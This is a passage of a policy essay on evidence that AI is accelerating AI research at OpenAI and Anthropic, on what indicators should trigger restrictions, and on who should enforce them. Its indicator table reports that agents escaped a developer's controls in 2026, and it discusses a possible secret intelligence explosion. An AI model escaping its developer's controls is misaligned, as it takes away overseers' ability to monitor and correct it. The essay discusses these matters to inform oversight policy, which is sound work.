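In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's researchers (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined a more technical sign of progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. They used figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. On the usual scale, this means the probability that models gave the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen at a rate of about 17% a year since.

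Something important clearly changed at OpenAI, but the loss figures are not enough to identify the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, which would mean that two years of ordinary human research paid off all at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

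METR has also studied Anthropic, and the evidence there is closer to the point at issue. Its estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, compares the year to October 2026 with the year before it. The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of a capability index. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to produce this result:

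1. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total with no extra growth in computing power. If it had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power are equally important, the required increase in labor is the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times.
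3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the current figure would have to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold speedup is possible only if AI greatly accelerates at least 90% of what researchers do. That is hard to reconcile with agents that abandon good ideas after weak tests, unless Anthropic's internal models are much better or its research requires less judgment about when to drop an idea. Otherwise, some of the doubling must have another cause.

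OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was simply getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

The public can't settle this question because it can't see most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR's conclusion still deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because its researchers saw the redacted evidence, but they warn that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

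### What the two sides agreed in 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted part of the objection a year earlier. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen). Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

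Several of its recommendations apply inside a developer:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and should explain in detail why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside safety researchers should have a legal safe harbor.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the companies are doing.
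- Today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centers and technology companies.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI while the public knows nothing about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept auditing during training, long before a model enters any sector, so it would be unfair to say that they want to leave frontier development alone. But they have not accepted a power to stop a developer when the auditors find something alarming.

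Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have "failed" and/or be "no longer useful". Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. Their opponents, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, conceded that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived or came close. In November 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

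The concession in the statement does not settle whether internal deployment counts as real-world use. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI can emerge only through long interaction with the real world, not in a laboratory. If a company used a system internally to do all of its research, they could argue that it was not yet strong AGI because it had not been proven elsewhere. Their opponents could answer that the company had already deployed it for the work that mattered most.

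Both sides predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but events in mathematics have already contradicted this. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). gw guesses that the model behind it resulted from the recent jump in OpenAI's pretraining.

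The agents may have drawn on human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The result is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between tasks, because a computer can check a proof. But it came more than two years before the date in the statement, which is a reason to be less confident about the other limits they expect.

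### What should trigger a change of course

A reader commenting on the joint statement asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The signatories promised to develop measures that could distinguish between the futures the two sides expect. Narayanan and Kapoor have since named what they want to track, including how soon agents overcome their weaknesses at open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues describe this work as a source of early warning. They have not specified a result that would make them support stronger restrictions.

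The evidence from 2026 suggests several candidates.

| Observation | Position in early December 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a developer's rate of progress | Probably reached at Anthropic, according to METR | A late gain from a known method looks the same |
| Progress keeps accelerating after that | Too early to tell | Public data are sparse and noisy |
| Agents write good papers on open research questions | Two clear rejections | Outsiders can't test internal models |
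| Pretraining loss passes an agreed limit | No agreed limit | It misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Agents escape a developer's controls | Happened in 2026 | Careless testing may be the main cause |

Continued acceleration would be the most informative evidence. Cotra expects faster research to produce better AI, which would make research faster again. If gw and nostalgebraist are right, each company got a single boost and should now improve steadily at its new pace. Another year or so of data could show who is closer to the truth, but that might be too long to wait, because Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Measurement may also get harder. Another METR analysis, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

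Governments could therefore combine several indicators and match the response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose three independent indicators each have a 20% chance of a false alarm in a safe year and a 70% chance of detecting real danger.

| Act when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is positive | 49% | 97% |
| At least two are | 10% | 78% |
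| All three are | 1% | 34% |

If the response is only to send inspectors, a false alarm does little harm, so one positive indicator should be enough. Before ordering a developer to stop using a model for research, a government might reasonably wait for two. If it waited for all three, it would usually miss the danger. Real indicators would not be fully independent, since the same redactions or faulty tests could distort several of them, so combining them would help less than if they were.

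### Who would decide

At present, AI companies mostly decide how frontier development is governed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when its models progress twice as fast as they did before AI was much help and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has. Anthropic both wrote and interprets the policy, and the company now has investors to consider.

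Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In November he suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

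Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published the company's own loss figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that a limit based on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within it and still make its models much more capable. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's account, adds that a company could spend the waiting time inventing better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit rose.

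An agreement among rivals also requires trust. Clark summarizes *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, in which two companies compete to develop a technology that could destroy them both. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. More openness does not always help, because a company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to stop first. At a middling level of trust, this waiting can break an agreement that would otherwise have held. The model has only two companies and simplifies their motives, but it gives a reason not to let companies decide for themselves whether to stop.

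A public authority could remove some of that uncertainty by applying the same rule to every large developer at once. It would need to see the evidence that Anthropic showed METR but redacted from the published report. Bank supervisors routinely handle commercial secrets, so confidentiality is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to withhold it from the government. Clark describes 23 proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, including more transparency about automated research and more government expertise.

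Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to worry about giving this power to an official who could use it against a company the president dislikes, as the Pentagon used its powers against Anthropic. One safeguard would be to divide the work. Legislators would define the triggers and the response to each, independent evaluators would take the measurements, and an agency would apply the rule, subject to quick court review. The law should also count a developer's refusal to let the evaluators in as a positive result, because otherwise a company with alarming evidence would do better to hide it.
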